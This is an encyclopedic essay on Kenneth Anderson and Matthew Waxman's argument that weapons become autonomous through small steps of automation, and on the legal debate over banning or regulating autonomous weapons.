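# Kenneth Anderson's argument that weapons become autonomous step by step

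## The dispute over autonomous weapons that Anderson joined in 2012

The incremental thesis is the American law professor Kenneth Anderson's claim that weapons become autonomous through many small steps of automation, with no clear break between the last human-controlled weapon and the first autonomous one. Anderson set it out from 2012 on, mostly with Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School. They conclude from it that the drafters of a preemptive ban (a treaty that forbids a class of weapons before they are in general use) could not draw a workable line. They also conclude that regulation should develop along with the technology.

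In November 2012 the US Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that can "select and engage targets" by itself after someone has activated it, with no further action by an operator. Since 2014 states have discussed such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members can add protocols on particular weapons. Campaigners want a new treaty that bans autonomous weapons. Anderson and Waxman answer that existing law governs them.

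### The two lawyers and Anderson's earlier writing

Anderson teaches at American University's Washington College of Law and writes on international law, the laws of war and weapons technology. Waxman chairs Columbia's National Security Law Program and earlier held senior policy positions at the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council. In 2012 both belonged to the Task Force on National Security and Law at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, where they first presented *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), the essay that began their joint work on autonomous weapons.

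By 2012, Anderson had been writing about armed robots for five years. In *The ethics of robot soldiers?* (2007), a post on his blog, he called the growing use of robots in US operations inevitable and, on balance, a very good idea. He thought that trying to make a robot fight lawfully involved no new ethical theory. A programmer would have to translate an ideal human soldier's way of deciding into machine terms. But he argued that humans have no defensible method for weighing military advantage against harm to civilians, so the programmer would have none to translate.

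A picture of successive steps came the next year. In *Battlefield Robotics, a Very Brief Introduction* (2008), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Anderson sorted the field into four layers:

- robots that only observe;
- armed drones such as the Predator, which a distant human operates in real time;
- armed ground vehicles under the same kind of remote control, which the US military first sent to Iraq for field testing in 2007;
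- robots with "independent decision-making in the use of weapons", a long way off if they ever came.

One reader objected that armies had crossed the line to autonomy long ago, with weapons that nobody can steer after launch. Anderson replied in *The Ethically Ideal Autonomous Battlefield Robot as Ethically Ideal Human Soldier?* (2008), which drew on a talk he had given to the Hoover task force that month. He granted that "fire and forget" weapons were an intermediate step toward complete autonomy, but wrote that losing control of a weapon in flight differs in principle from handing over the discretion to launch it. Anderson therefore already believed in 2008 that weapons approach autonomy in steps and that there is a threshold to cross. In 2012 he added the claim that nobody would be able to tell when a weapon was crossing it.

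In 2009 Anderson had not settled whether it would be wrong to let a machine decide when to fire. That January, John Pike of the website GlobalSecurity.org predicted that the US Army would deploy robot killers within a decade. Anderson replied in *John Pike on "Stone-Cold Robot Killers on the Battlefield"* (2009) that robots would first take over jobs such as carrying supplies and ammunition, and that he would not rule out in advance a machine that makes better firing decisions than a person.

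The idea of a ban also predated 2012. In *When Machines Kill*, Mariner (2010) reported from a Berlin workshop where experts were considering new international standards for armed robots, possibly including a ban on those "deemed 'autonomous.'"

### Automation, autonomy and the loop

In the April 2012 draft of their essay, Anderson and Waxman borrowed the terms *automation* and *autonomy* from robotics. Automation means that a machine carries out pre-programmed actions in a well-defined and controlled setting, while autonomy means that it can generate its own actions as it adapts to changing and unpredictable surroundings. They placed both on one continuum, along which weapons gradually "slide" toward genuine autonomy.

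Their opponents used almost the same vocabulary. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch borrowed its version of the terms from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. He distinguishes automatic robots, which work in structured environments, such as an arm painting a car, from autonomous robots, which work in open ones. Human Rights Watch used this distinction to sort weapons into kinds. It classed existing missile defences as automatic, though it also called them a step toward greater autonomy.

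The Defense Department instead defines autonomy by who selects the target. A gun that follows a fixed program to shoot down incoming missiles is only automated in the roboticists' sense, but it selects and engages targets by itself. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), a longer essay for the Hoover Institution, Anderson and Waxman therefore counted some missile defences as autonomous weapons that already exist. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), they more cautiously called such systems highly automated, adding that some people would call them autonomous. This wavering is awkward for anyone who wants a clean definition, but it comes close to being evidence for the incremental thesis.

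The dispute does not cover landmines, even though they explode without an operator's command. Anderson and Waxman read "select" as "select among", so an autonomous weapon must make some kind of computed choice between targets. A mine only reacts to being stepped on. The Defense Department also left mines out of its policy.

A second set of terms describes the human's role. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only on a human command, as armed drones did in 2012. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets without any human input.

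The middle term, "on the loop", sets no minimum for how much influence the operator must have. An operator with half a second to veto an attack is formally on the loop but may have no real influence on what happens. Writing alone in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?* (2016), Anderson called the operator's role in some very fast defensive systems more "decorative" than real. Judging a weapon's autonomy therefore requires knowing how quickly it acts and what its operator can grasp in that time, as well as what its software does.

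### The rules on which the argument relies

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how wars are fought. According to Anderson and Waxman, it makes a weapon unlawful in itself if the weapon is indiscriminate by nature in the uses it was designed for, if it inflicts needless suffering on combatants, or if nobody can control its harmful effects, as with a biological agent. Very few weapons are unlawful on these grounds. Anderson and Waxman hold that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful in itself, and many specialists in this law, though not all, agree.

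Far more often the law restricts how armed forces use a weapon that is lawful in itself. Three rules on targeting matter here:

- *Distinction*: attackers must tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones.
- *Proportionality*: attackers must weigh the military advantage they expect against the civilian harm they expect, and the harm must not be excessive in relation to the advantage.
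- *Precautions in attack*: attackers must take feasible steps to spare the civilian population. The law judges a commander's decision by the information available at the time and not by hindsight.

Proportionality is the hardest of these to program. Anderson and Waxman conceded in 2012 that weighing civilian harm against military advantage means comparing "apples and oranges", and that no accepted formula gives a definite answer in a particular case. They still sketched how a program would have to work. It would estimate the harm and the advantage, subtract, and hold fire if the result exceeded some fixed standard of "excessive". The difficulty is that someone must first supply that standard and a common scale for measuring harm and advantage.

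How hard it is for a machine to recognise civilians and weigh the harm to them depends on where it fights. Air combat over the open ocean involves hardly any civilians, but in a city where fighters mix with residents, both tasks become very difficult. Anderson and Waxman therefore conclude that the same autonomous weapon may be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. They add that the machine need not meet every legal requirement by itself, because a commander who knows its limits still decides whether to use it.

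Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions obliges each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but conducts such reviews. Anderson and Waxman learned in interviews that US military lawyers had rejected proposed weapons in recent years, including blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch also wants states to carry out early reviews, but it disagrees with Anderson and Waxman about whether reviews are enough.

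### The two documents of November 2012

Two publications, released two days apart, shaped the dispute. The first was *Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch wrote with the International Human Rights Clinic of Harvard Law School and released on November 19. They set out to determine whether fully autonomous weapons would obey international humanitarian law and preserve the other restraints that protect civilians in war, and concluded that the weapons would do neither. They argued that the legal rules often require human judgment. To tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, for example, a soldier has to understand the intentions behind a person's actions, which they said a robot could not do. They called on all states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding international instrument and national law.

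The ban's proponents said the weapons did not yet exist, but cited predictions that they could arrive within 20 to 30 years. Their definition covered weapons with the human out of the loop, as well as weapons with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that they are "effectively out-of-the-loop".

On November 21 the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), signed by Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter. It was meant to set policy for developing and using autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, and to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". It chiefly required designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

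The Department then set limits on how each kind of weapon could be used. It allowed semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a human has selected, to use lethal force. Human-supervised autonomous weapons were allowed to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select humans as targets. Other autonomous weapons were allowed to apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic attack, against equipment. For any use beyond these limits, two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

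Human Rights Watch, in its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), welcomed the Directive as "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, with the possibility of waivers. Anderson and Waxman read it in almost the opposite way. They thought the Department took for granted that automation, even to the point of autonomy in some circumstances, is a legitimate aim of weapons design. Their reading fits the text better, because theDirective made lethal autonomy harder to approve but forbade no class of weapon outright. Human Rights Watch made a stronger point when it complained that nobody had explained what an "appropriate" level of judgment is, and asked whether one operator in charge of a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet the standard. The Department replaced the Directive in January 2023 with a new version under the same number and title.

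The two definitions overlap but differ on human-supervised weapons. As Human Rights Watch pointed out, the Department's term "autonomous weapon system" covers every human-supervised system that selects its own targets, however good the supervision. Human Rights Watch's own term, "fully autonomous," covers such a system only if the supervision has become nominal, so it excludes one whose operator has ample time to intervene. Because supervision can weaken by degrees, applying the campaigners' term requires a judgment about when it has become nominal.

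In an April 2013 post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Anderson called the two approaches "strongly incompatible, indeed opposite". He and Waxman described the dispute more mildly in 2017, comparing the two sides to ships passing in the night because the Department was dealing with current research and development while Human Rights Watch based its case largely on predictions about the long run.

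### The texts from 2012 to 2017

Anderson and Waxman had their thesis before either document existed. The draft of *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* is dated April 5, 2012. They announced it three weeks later on Lawfare, a national security law blog, where they wrote that a system comes to seem genuinely autonomous at some point "that can't quite be identified save looking backwards". In his own companion post on Opinio Juris, Anderson described a technology that advances in "little tiny steps".

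The finished article appeared in the December 1, 2012 issue of the magazine *Policy Review*. Anderson later recalled on Opinio Juris that the paper had come out some months before the two November documents, but this is true only of the draft. On November 26, a few days before the magazine's issue date, the two lawyers answered *Losing Humanity* directly. In *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique* (2012), they denied that there would be any "determinate, ascertainable break-point" between the human-controlled system and the machine-controlled one.

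In the Hoover essay, published on April 10, 2013, Anderson and Waxman revised and extended the magazine article and adopted the Defense Department's definition. They also qualified their forecast, writing that automation would spread everywhere but genuine autonomy in weapons would probably remain rare for the foreseeable future. With Daniel Reisner, they addressed the legal questions in "Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2014), which, according to their notice on Lawfare, ends with recommendations for adapting existing law to greater weapon autonomy.

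Anderson's 2016 article in a Temple University law journal is the only text in this series, apart from his blog posts, that he wrote alone. He asked why governments were rushing to negotiate over weapons that were still hypothetical while showing little interest in a treaty on cyber-weapons, which were already in use and spreading. He also argued that a total preemptive ban would be a moral mistake because it would give up technology that might reduce harm to civilians and soldiers.

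The last work in the series is the 2017 chapter that Anderson and Waxman wrote for *The Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation, and Technology*. By then they put somewhat more emphasis on the operator and less on the machine. They described the boundary between a highly automated weapon and an autonomous one as "a function of both machine and human parameters together", and said that it moves as the technology changes.

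## Anderson's case that autonomy comes in small steps

Anderson and Waxman expected the human role to shrink even if no armed force wanted a fully autonomous weapon, because armed forces would keep finding good reasons to automate one more function. In 2012 they knew of no US plans to take humans out of the decision to fire from a drone. Michael W. Lewis, a reader of Opinio Juris, commented that he had yet to meet a commander who supported the idea, and Anderson replied that his experience was the same.

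### The pressures toward automation

Some of these reasons come from combat itself. Other things being equal, the faster side wins, and machines react faster than people. Anderson and Waxman explain this with the "OODA loop", a model by the fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd in which each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A pilot who gets through the loop faster than an opponent has the advantage. Anderson and Waxman expected an uncrewed aircraft with automated flight and weapons to get through it fastest. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) traced this trend back to anti-aircraft guns of the Second World War, which estimated a bomber's path mechanically and fired at the point it would reach.

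Political pressure to protect soldiers and civilians adds to the demand. A robot can take a soldier's place under fire. Attacking a target sooner after identifying it can also protect civilians, since bystanders have less time to arrive. Anderson and colleagues cited the 2011 war in Libya, where NATO's crewed jets were reportedly too slow to hit fast-moving vehicles accurately in cities, and the allies asked the United States for surveillance drones and then for armed ones. Libya is a poor example of what automation can do, because the drones helped by getting closer and staying overhead longer, and a human still fired their missiles.

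Civilian companies develop sensors, robotics and AI for self-driving cars and surgical robots whether or not armed forces ask for them. In their 2012 draft, Anderson and Waxman compared a weapon with a robot that looks after an elderly person at home and must decide when to take emergency action. They thought the software behind the two machines' decisions would not be very different. With Reisner, they later added that people who come to trust self-driving cars may well demand similar technology in war if it reduces harm.

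### From the aircraft to its weapons

Designers often automate functions unrelated to firing, such as takeoff and landing, before they automate the weapon itself. In 2012 the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, could already take off and land by itself. Nearly all crashes of the Reaper, an armed drone, had happened while humans were landing it, so automating its landings was a priority.

A fighter aircraft's weapons have to work at the speed of the aircraft. If designers automate its flight so that it can outmanoeuvre an enemy aircraft that is also becoming more automated, at some point it will turn and react faster than a person can follow. A weapon that waits for a person then limits what the aircraft can do. Anderson wrote of this outcome, "We didn't start out intending to automate the weapons". Fighters also attack targets on the ground, so automation that began with air combat may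 spread to places where civilians live.

Remote control is vulnerable because an enemy can jam or hack the link between operator and weapon. A 2011 British defence ministry paper required any armed system to keep a two-way data link with its controllers. Anderson and Waxman answered that this link might be one of the easiest points to attack. Some stealthy surveillance drones already received only short bursts of commands, which set off pre-programmed routines. The next step would be to cut the link and let the weapon follow its programming.

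In each case the engineers are solving some other problem, such as slow reactions or a vulnerable radio signal, and the human role shrinks as a side effect. A government could therefore sincerely promise never to seek autonomy and still end up with it. Lewis suggested that the law might have a similar effect. If courts came close to holding commanders strictly liable for any harm to civilians, a commander who trusted the software more than the operator might order an automated attack. Anderson agreed that such a standard would probably have many unintended consequences.

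### The scout robot, step by step

Anderson and Waxman illustrate the process with a small armed robot that scouts ahead of peacekeepers in a city where snipers may be hiding. The 2012 draft has the first two of these steps, and Anderson and Waxman added the third in 2013:

1. The robot looks for the signatures of certain enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. The human is in the loop.
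2. The robot starts the attack by itself, and the operator decides only whether to veto it. The human is on the loop.
3. The robot selects its target and fires by itself, but asks for higher-level permission when it expects civilian harm above a set level. A human decides these cases only, and the robot's own estimate determines which cases they are.

The operator need not be on the battlefield at any of these steps. In 2017 Anderson and Waxman divided the third step in two. A simpler robot would request permission whenever it identified civilians, while a more advanced one would estimate the harm and hold its fire on its own. They conceded that the more advanced version might be science fiction. In both 2014 and 2017 they wrote that no existing weapon could determine who is a civilian or estimate harm when choosing targets.

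The first and second steps could use the same sensors, gun and software, but if the operator does nothing, the robot holds its fire at the first step and shoots at the second. Under the Defense Department's definition, the robot becomes an autonomous weapon system at the second step, so the example contains a sharper break than its authors suggest. The break matters more when jamming cuts the robot's link to its operator. A robot at the first step then cannot fire, whereas one at the second can still attack unless its designers have programmed it to stop.

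In practice, though, an operator who approves every alert within a second, with no way to check it, has hardly more control than one who can only veto. Ian Henderson, another reader of the Opinio Juris post, asked whether a human who authorises the shot adds anything without an independent way to verify the target. Anderson agreed, and said that both humans and machines depend on the technology that identifies threats.

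### Phalanx, Patriot, Aegis and Iron Dome

Several missile defences had already taken some of these steps, so Anderson and Waxman could use real examples, which vary from text to text. The 2012 draft names only Aegis, in a footnote, and the version in *Policy Review*, which has no footnotes, describes automated naval defences without naming any. The texts of 2013 and 2014 name Patriot, Phalanx and Iron Dome. The 2017 chapter names Patriot, Aegis and Iron Dome.

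- *Phalanx* is a rapid-fire gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. Its radar finds and tracks an incoming missile, and its computer aims and fires. A human decides when to switch it to automatic mode.
- *Patriot* is a ground-based missile battery. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its software classifies them. Operators either authorise each launch or, in automatic mode, supervise and intervene if they see a mistake.
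- *Aegis* connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. It has four levels of human control. According to P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* (2009), from which the draft took this detail, the crew shares the decisions at the first level, sets only the priorities at the second and watches at the third. At the fourth, called "casualty" mode, the system acts without human intervention.
- *Iron Dome* is Israel's defence against rockets. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, so that the battery can ignore those that will fall on empty ground. Operators activate the system and can override it.

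With all four systems, people make the most important choice before the attack begins, when they decide which mode to use. Once it begins, they may have only seconds to respond, and several missiles may arrive at once. This is why Anderson and Waxman said that human decisions are too slow for the task.

In the 2012 draft, Anderson and Waxman also warned about systems that leave the final decision to a human. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The draft misdates the case to the early 1980s. In its account, Aegis misidentified the airliner, and although the system was not in an automatic firing mode, the crew relied on its judgment and fired. Anderson and Waxman concluded that people under pressure often trust a machine's judgment over their own.

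The US Navy's investigation blamed the crew more than the machine. It found that Aegis had worked as designed and had shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. The case is therefore weaker evidence of blind trust in machines than the draft implies, and better evidence that a human in the loop may not understand what the machine is showing. The cases Henderson pointed to fit the draft's lesson more closely, because Patriot operators trusted the system's classification and fired on friendly aircraft. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

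### How far they expected autonomy to go

Anderson and Waxman expected many early autonomous weapons either to fight only other machines, as missile defences do, or to operate where there are few civilians, for example against a submarine. They thought responsible states would probably also program the weapons with simple, strict rules, such as never firing when a person is within a certain distance of the target. In 2017 they argued that full autonomy would stay rare because only a special need, above all for speed, would justify the expense.

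They expected less of other states. Someone, "maybe in China, maybe in Russia", would probably build and sell a weapon, meant for cities full of civilians, that attacked whatever was shooting and could not take bystanders into account. Such a weapon is much easier to build than a lawful one. Armies facing it would want faster and more autonomous defences, so one side's careless design could push the other further along the continuum.

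### Weapons since 2012

The war in Ukraine is the biggest test of these forecasts so far. Drones now account for more than 95 percent of battlefield strikes, according to Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This figure is little evidence of autonomy, because it includes drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target.

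Automated final guidance is more relevant. A pilot picks a target on the screen, and software steers the drone through the last stretch of its flight, where jamming often cuts the link. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. A gain that large is reason enough for an army at war to want the software, whatever its views on autonomy. By October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). NPR calls it autonomous, but the Defense Department would call a drone of this kind semi-autonomous as long as a human has selected the target.

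Software has also begun to help find targets. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (Ukrainian for "Found it, hit it, now without an operator"), Martyshchenko quotes a description of AI that marks a target from a kilometre away, sometimes before the operator has seen it. This is the first step of the scout-robot example, on a flying machine. Ground robots have spread too, and Livingstone (2026) wrote in *'We don't have infantry'* that Ukraine's front line is "increasingly held by machines". Her headline suggests that an army may use robots because it is short of soldiers, a pressure that Anderson and Waxman did not stress.

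Russia appears to have gone further. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, uses AI to search for and select targets. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian drones with an autonomous guidance system struck Kyiv on December 2, 2026, and that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. The systems run on small, widely available computers, one of which costs about $100. Kryzhanivska also cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who wrote that Russia sent roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours, partly to test and adjust their AI guidance. These reports show that the capability is cheap and that Russia is trying out related technology on a city, though they don't prove that the drones that hit Kyiv chose their own targets.

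The change has mostly come in steps. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) described how both sides in the war added autonomous features to existing drones and developed new ones. The features took over navigation, target recognition and the final approach, each of which is useful without the others. But the steps came quickly. Anderson and Waxman wrote in 2013 of people accepting machine decisions "over successive decades", while Russia began developing these guidance technologies in 2023 and within about three years had designs that could carry out the whole sequence.

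Jamming drove much of this, as they had predicted, but it did not always lead to autonomy. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam and which keeps the pilot in control until impact. The incremental thesis therefore describes a strong tendency that armed forces can sometimes avoid.

The forecast about early uses has been less accurate. The drones in Ukraine attack vehicles, positions and people, and some fly into cities. Offensive weapons that select targets also predate the debate. In the 1980s Israel developed the Harpy, a loitering munition, or small aircraft that circles over an area and then crashes into a target. The Harpy searches for enemy radars and dives at one without further orders. It fits part of the forecast because it attacks machines, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2014 statement that existing systems were generally limited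 to defence. Newer loitering munitions usually need a human's approval to attack, though *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, notes that they appear able to attack without it.

Regular use of full autonomy still seems rare, as Anderson and Waxman expected. McAuliffe wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within a few years. The news agency UNN (2026) reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication") that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. The expectation that full autonomy would be rare may not hold much longer. NPR also reported that Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, had warned that AI might lead battlefield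 decisions as early as 2027.

### Bode and Watts on what the small steps removed

Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts, then at the University of Hertfordshire, studied air defence systems, the same kind of weapon Anderson and Waxman had relied on. For their report, *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they catalogued 28 of these systems and examined several notorious failures, including the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 and Iran's shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. They cite an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that 89 states operate air defence systems.

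Their account of the history supports the incremental thesis. Bode wrote in a summary that, over decades, the development and use of automated air defences have "incrementally diminished meaningful human control" in specific situations. Meaningful human control is a proposed legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use force. In their view, it requires operators to understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the surrounding situation and be able to question the machine's conclusions. An operator with a few seconds and one screen may meet none of these conditions.

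Bode and Watts interpret the change differently from Anderson and Waxman. They argue that each new system set a precedent for how little human control is acceptable, although no government had openly debated the question. They consider it part of the problem that nobody intended the change. Their similar later study of loitering munitions, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, covers offensive weapons since the 1980s.

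Anderson and Waxman themselves warned in 2013 that people may wrongly believe an operator can remain "on the loop" when that operator has too little time or information to make a real decision. They treated this as a risk to check in each system, through design, training and testing. Bode and Watts found the same problem across air defence systems, which armed forces had used for decades. Because they studied famous failures, their evidence cannot show how often operators notice a mistake and stop the machine. But it counts against the assumption that existing air defences are a reassuring example of human supervision.

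## Whether gradual change makes a ban unworkable

Weapons could become autonomous by small steps and a treaty could still ban them. To get from the incremental thesis to an unworkable ban, Anderson and Waxman need further premises about what states can agree on and what they can check. Written out in full, the inference runs like this:

1. No clear break separates automated weapons from autonomous ones.
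2. States therefore cannot agree on which weapons a treaty forbids.
3. A state can build a weapon with a human override and later reprogram it to do without one.
4. Outsiders cannot see the difference.
5. A ban is therefore easy to evade.

In their 2013 Hoover essay, Anderson and Waxman wrote that as the human role shrinks, "agreeing on what constitutes a prohibited autonomous weapon will be unattainable". They added that any agreement would still face the usual problem of states defecting, which is worse when the technology also has civilian uses.

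The scout robot's first two versions could share all their hardware, so an inspector could take the machine apart without learning which program it would run in a war. But this problem has little to do with gradual change, because a treaty with a sharp definition would have it too. The incremental thesis supports the claim that states can't agree on a line, but the claim that they would cheat depends on the ability to reprogram weapons.

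Anderson and Waxman did not think that gradual change disposes of the case against autonomy. They listed four objections to it: that no machine will ever be able to follow the law of armed conflict, that it is wrong to take the human moral agent out of the decision to kill, that nobody would answer for a machine's war crimes, and that leaders who risk fewer lives will go to war more readily. They conceded that incremental development does not make any of these wrong in itself, and answered them separately:

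- Nobody has grounds for saying what machines will be unable to do decades from now.
- The law has its greatest effect through the way a whole armed force plans and fights, so it should not depend on having an individual to prosecute.
- Withholding protection from soldiers and civilians in order to make leaders hesitate treats those people as hostages.

Anderson and his co-author, Matthew Waxman, found the moral objection to letting machines decide to kill hard to address, since it rests on a principle that people either accept or don't. Gradual change makes some weapons hard to classify, but for people who accept the principle, using a machine that clearly makes that decision itself is still wrong.

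### Two arguments that do not need the incremental thesis

Anderson and Waxman also argued that a ban would do little to restrain the states most likely to build and use autonomous weapons. This objection would apply even if every weapon were clearly autonomous or clearly not. Arms treaties in general face the same problem, so how serious it is here depends on how much a law-abiding state loses when a rival cheats. That loss could be large for a weapon whose main advantage is speed.

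Their other, humanitarian argument is that autonomous weapons might in the long run distinguish civilians from fighters better than frightened or vengeful soldiers do. Anderson and Waxman acknowledged that this benefit is only a possibility, but wrote that if a treaty also forbids research, future generations will not know what they gave up, and those who want a ban must accept responsibility for that risk. The argument is strongest against a ban on development, which Human Rights Watch had proposed in *Losing Humanity*, and much weaker against a treaty that forbids a few uses but allows research.

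### The case for drawing a line anyway

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic responded to 16 arguments against a ban in *Making the Case* (2016). On non-compliance, they argued that a ban creates a stigma, which can influence even states that never join. The history of landmines gives this some support. The United States stayed out of the 1997 treaty but hardly used antipersonnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The two groups also argued that a simple prohibition is easier to enforce than rules that depend on the circumstances of each attack, and that a ban on developing weapons need not stop civilian work on robotics.

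The best answer to Anderson and Waxman is an argument about timing. States are much less willing to give up a weapon once they have invested in it and their armed forces rely on it. Gradual change makes this worse, because a government that waits for the moment when weapons become autonomous will act too late if nobody can recognise that moment. Gradual change is therefore at least as good a reason to draw an early, somewhat arbitrary line as to draw none.

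The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, found a way to depend less on the boundary. In its May 2021 position it defined autonomous weapons broadly, as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, and did not propose to ban them all. It recommended two prohibitions. One covers weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and the other covers autonomous weapons that target people. For the rest it proposed restrictions:

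- limits on the type of target, for example only objects that are military by nature;
- limits on how long, over what area and on what scale a weapon operates;
- limits on the situation, for example only where no civilians are present;
- human supervision, with time to intervene and switch the weapon off.

Under these rules a ship could keep its Phalanx gun, which shoots at missiles. The scout robot would become unlawful at the step where it attacks snipers by default and its operator can only veto the attack. Whether Phalanx is called "highly automated" or "autonomous" would matter much less, because the treaty would regulate it by what it attacks and where. Some cases would remain doubtful, because predictability is a matter of degree and a weapon programmed to attack tanks also kills their crews.

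In 2013 Anderson and Waxman raised an objection that applies to treaties of this kind. They considered a regulatory protocol that would set permissible levels of automation for different operations, such as naval combat between machines, and feared that specific rules would soon be out of date and general ones would be empty. This worry is reasonable for a rule that names a sensor or a level of automation, but less convincing for a rule about attacking people, which new technology would not make obsolete.

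In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that both sides were wrong to treat autonomous weapons as a thing of the future. She defined them as systems that can independently select and engage targets based on information they gather and constraints programmed in advance, and found that states already had such systems in use. Her article shows that a definition can sort real weapons into autonomous and non-autonomous, which counts against the claim that gradual change makes this impossible. But Crootof thought a preemptive ban was unlikely to succeed, partly because states already relied on these weapons and other states had hardly protested. She argued for new international regulation instead.

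### Meaningful human control

Another way to avoid drawing the boundary is to define what the human must do. In 2013 the British advocacy group Article 36 began to argue that the law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. It later said this involves predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, human judgment in time to affect the outcome, and someone who is accountable. Human Rights Watch adopted the idea and came to define fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

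Anderson's step-by-step account fits air defences better than the older vocabulary does, because it explains how Bode and Watts could find a loss of control in systems that still formally included a human.

Anderson and Waxman object that the phrase is ambiguous, so states can all support it while disagreeing about how much time, information or influence an operator needs. The objection is fair, but Human Rights Watch had already made it about the Defense Department's "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Anderson and Waxman regard as a sensible basis for policy. The law of armed conflict also contains vague standards, such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions. Military lawyers apply them by building on earlier cases, as Anderson and Waxman themselves describe for proportionality.

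Their deeper objection is that the law should be neutral between human and machine. They wrote in 2013 that the moral question is whether a weapon behaves in the required way to the required standard, and that the "package" it comes in is secondary. In his 2016 article, Anderson argued that meaningful human control is redundant if it only restates the existing rules on targeting. If it adds something, it must require a human to take part in targeting whatever the results, usually on grounds of human dignity. That requirement could forbid the least harmful weapon, and he thought it would almost certainly conflict with principles meant to protect people from the effects of weapons.

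His dilemma leaves out the possibility that a rule can add something to the law and still serve to protect civilians. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack cannot weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, so requiring predictability helps commanders meet a duty they already have. Neutrality and human control conflict only where a machine demonstrably does better without a human than with one. Anderson and Waxman could not point to such a weapon for attacks among civilians. If one appears, there will be a real disagreement about whether being killed by a machine's decision is a wrong in itself.

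### Chemical weapons, blinding lasers and landmines

Earlier treaties have drawn workable lines across technology that varies by degree or can be converted from one use to another, mostly by referring to purpose, design or the way a weapon is set off.

Chlorine can purify water, but it can also kill soldiers. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 therefore counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless a state intends it for permitted purposes, such as industry or medicine, and holds it in types and quantities that fit those purposes. States declare their facilities and inspectors visit them. Anderson and Waxman acknowledged that the ban on poison gas had survived through the twentieth century with "very considerable effectiveness". Syria joined the convention in 2013, and inspectors later found that its air force had dropped chlorine, so the treaty did not prevent cheating, but investigators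 could at least find chemical traces. The comparison with autonomous weapons is weakest here, because deleting a weapon's human override leaves no such traces.

Blinding lasers are the nearest thing to a precedent for a preemptive ban. In 1995 the members of the CCW adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Laser power is a continuum, and a rangefinder can also damage an eye, so the drafters banned lasers designed for blinding and exempted accidental blinding caused by legitimate uses of other lasers. Human Rights Watch, in *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), held the protocol up as a model. Anderson and Waxman instead mention blinding lasers as a weapon that Defense Department lawyers rejected in an internal review. The treaty and the internal review both worked against blinding lasers, so the case is poor evidence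 that states must choose between the two methods. Blinding lasers were also easy to give up, because armies had other ways of disabling an enemy.

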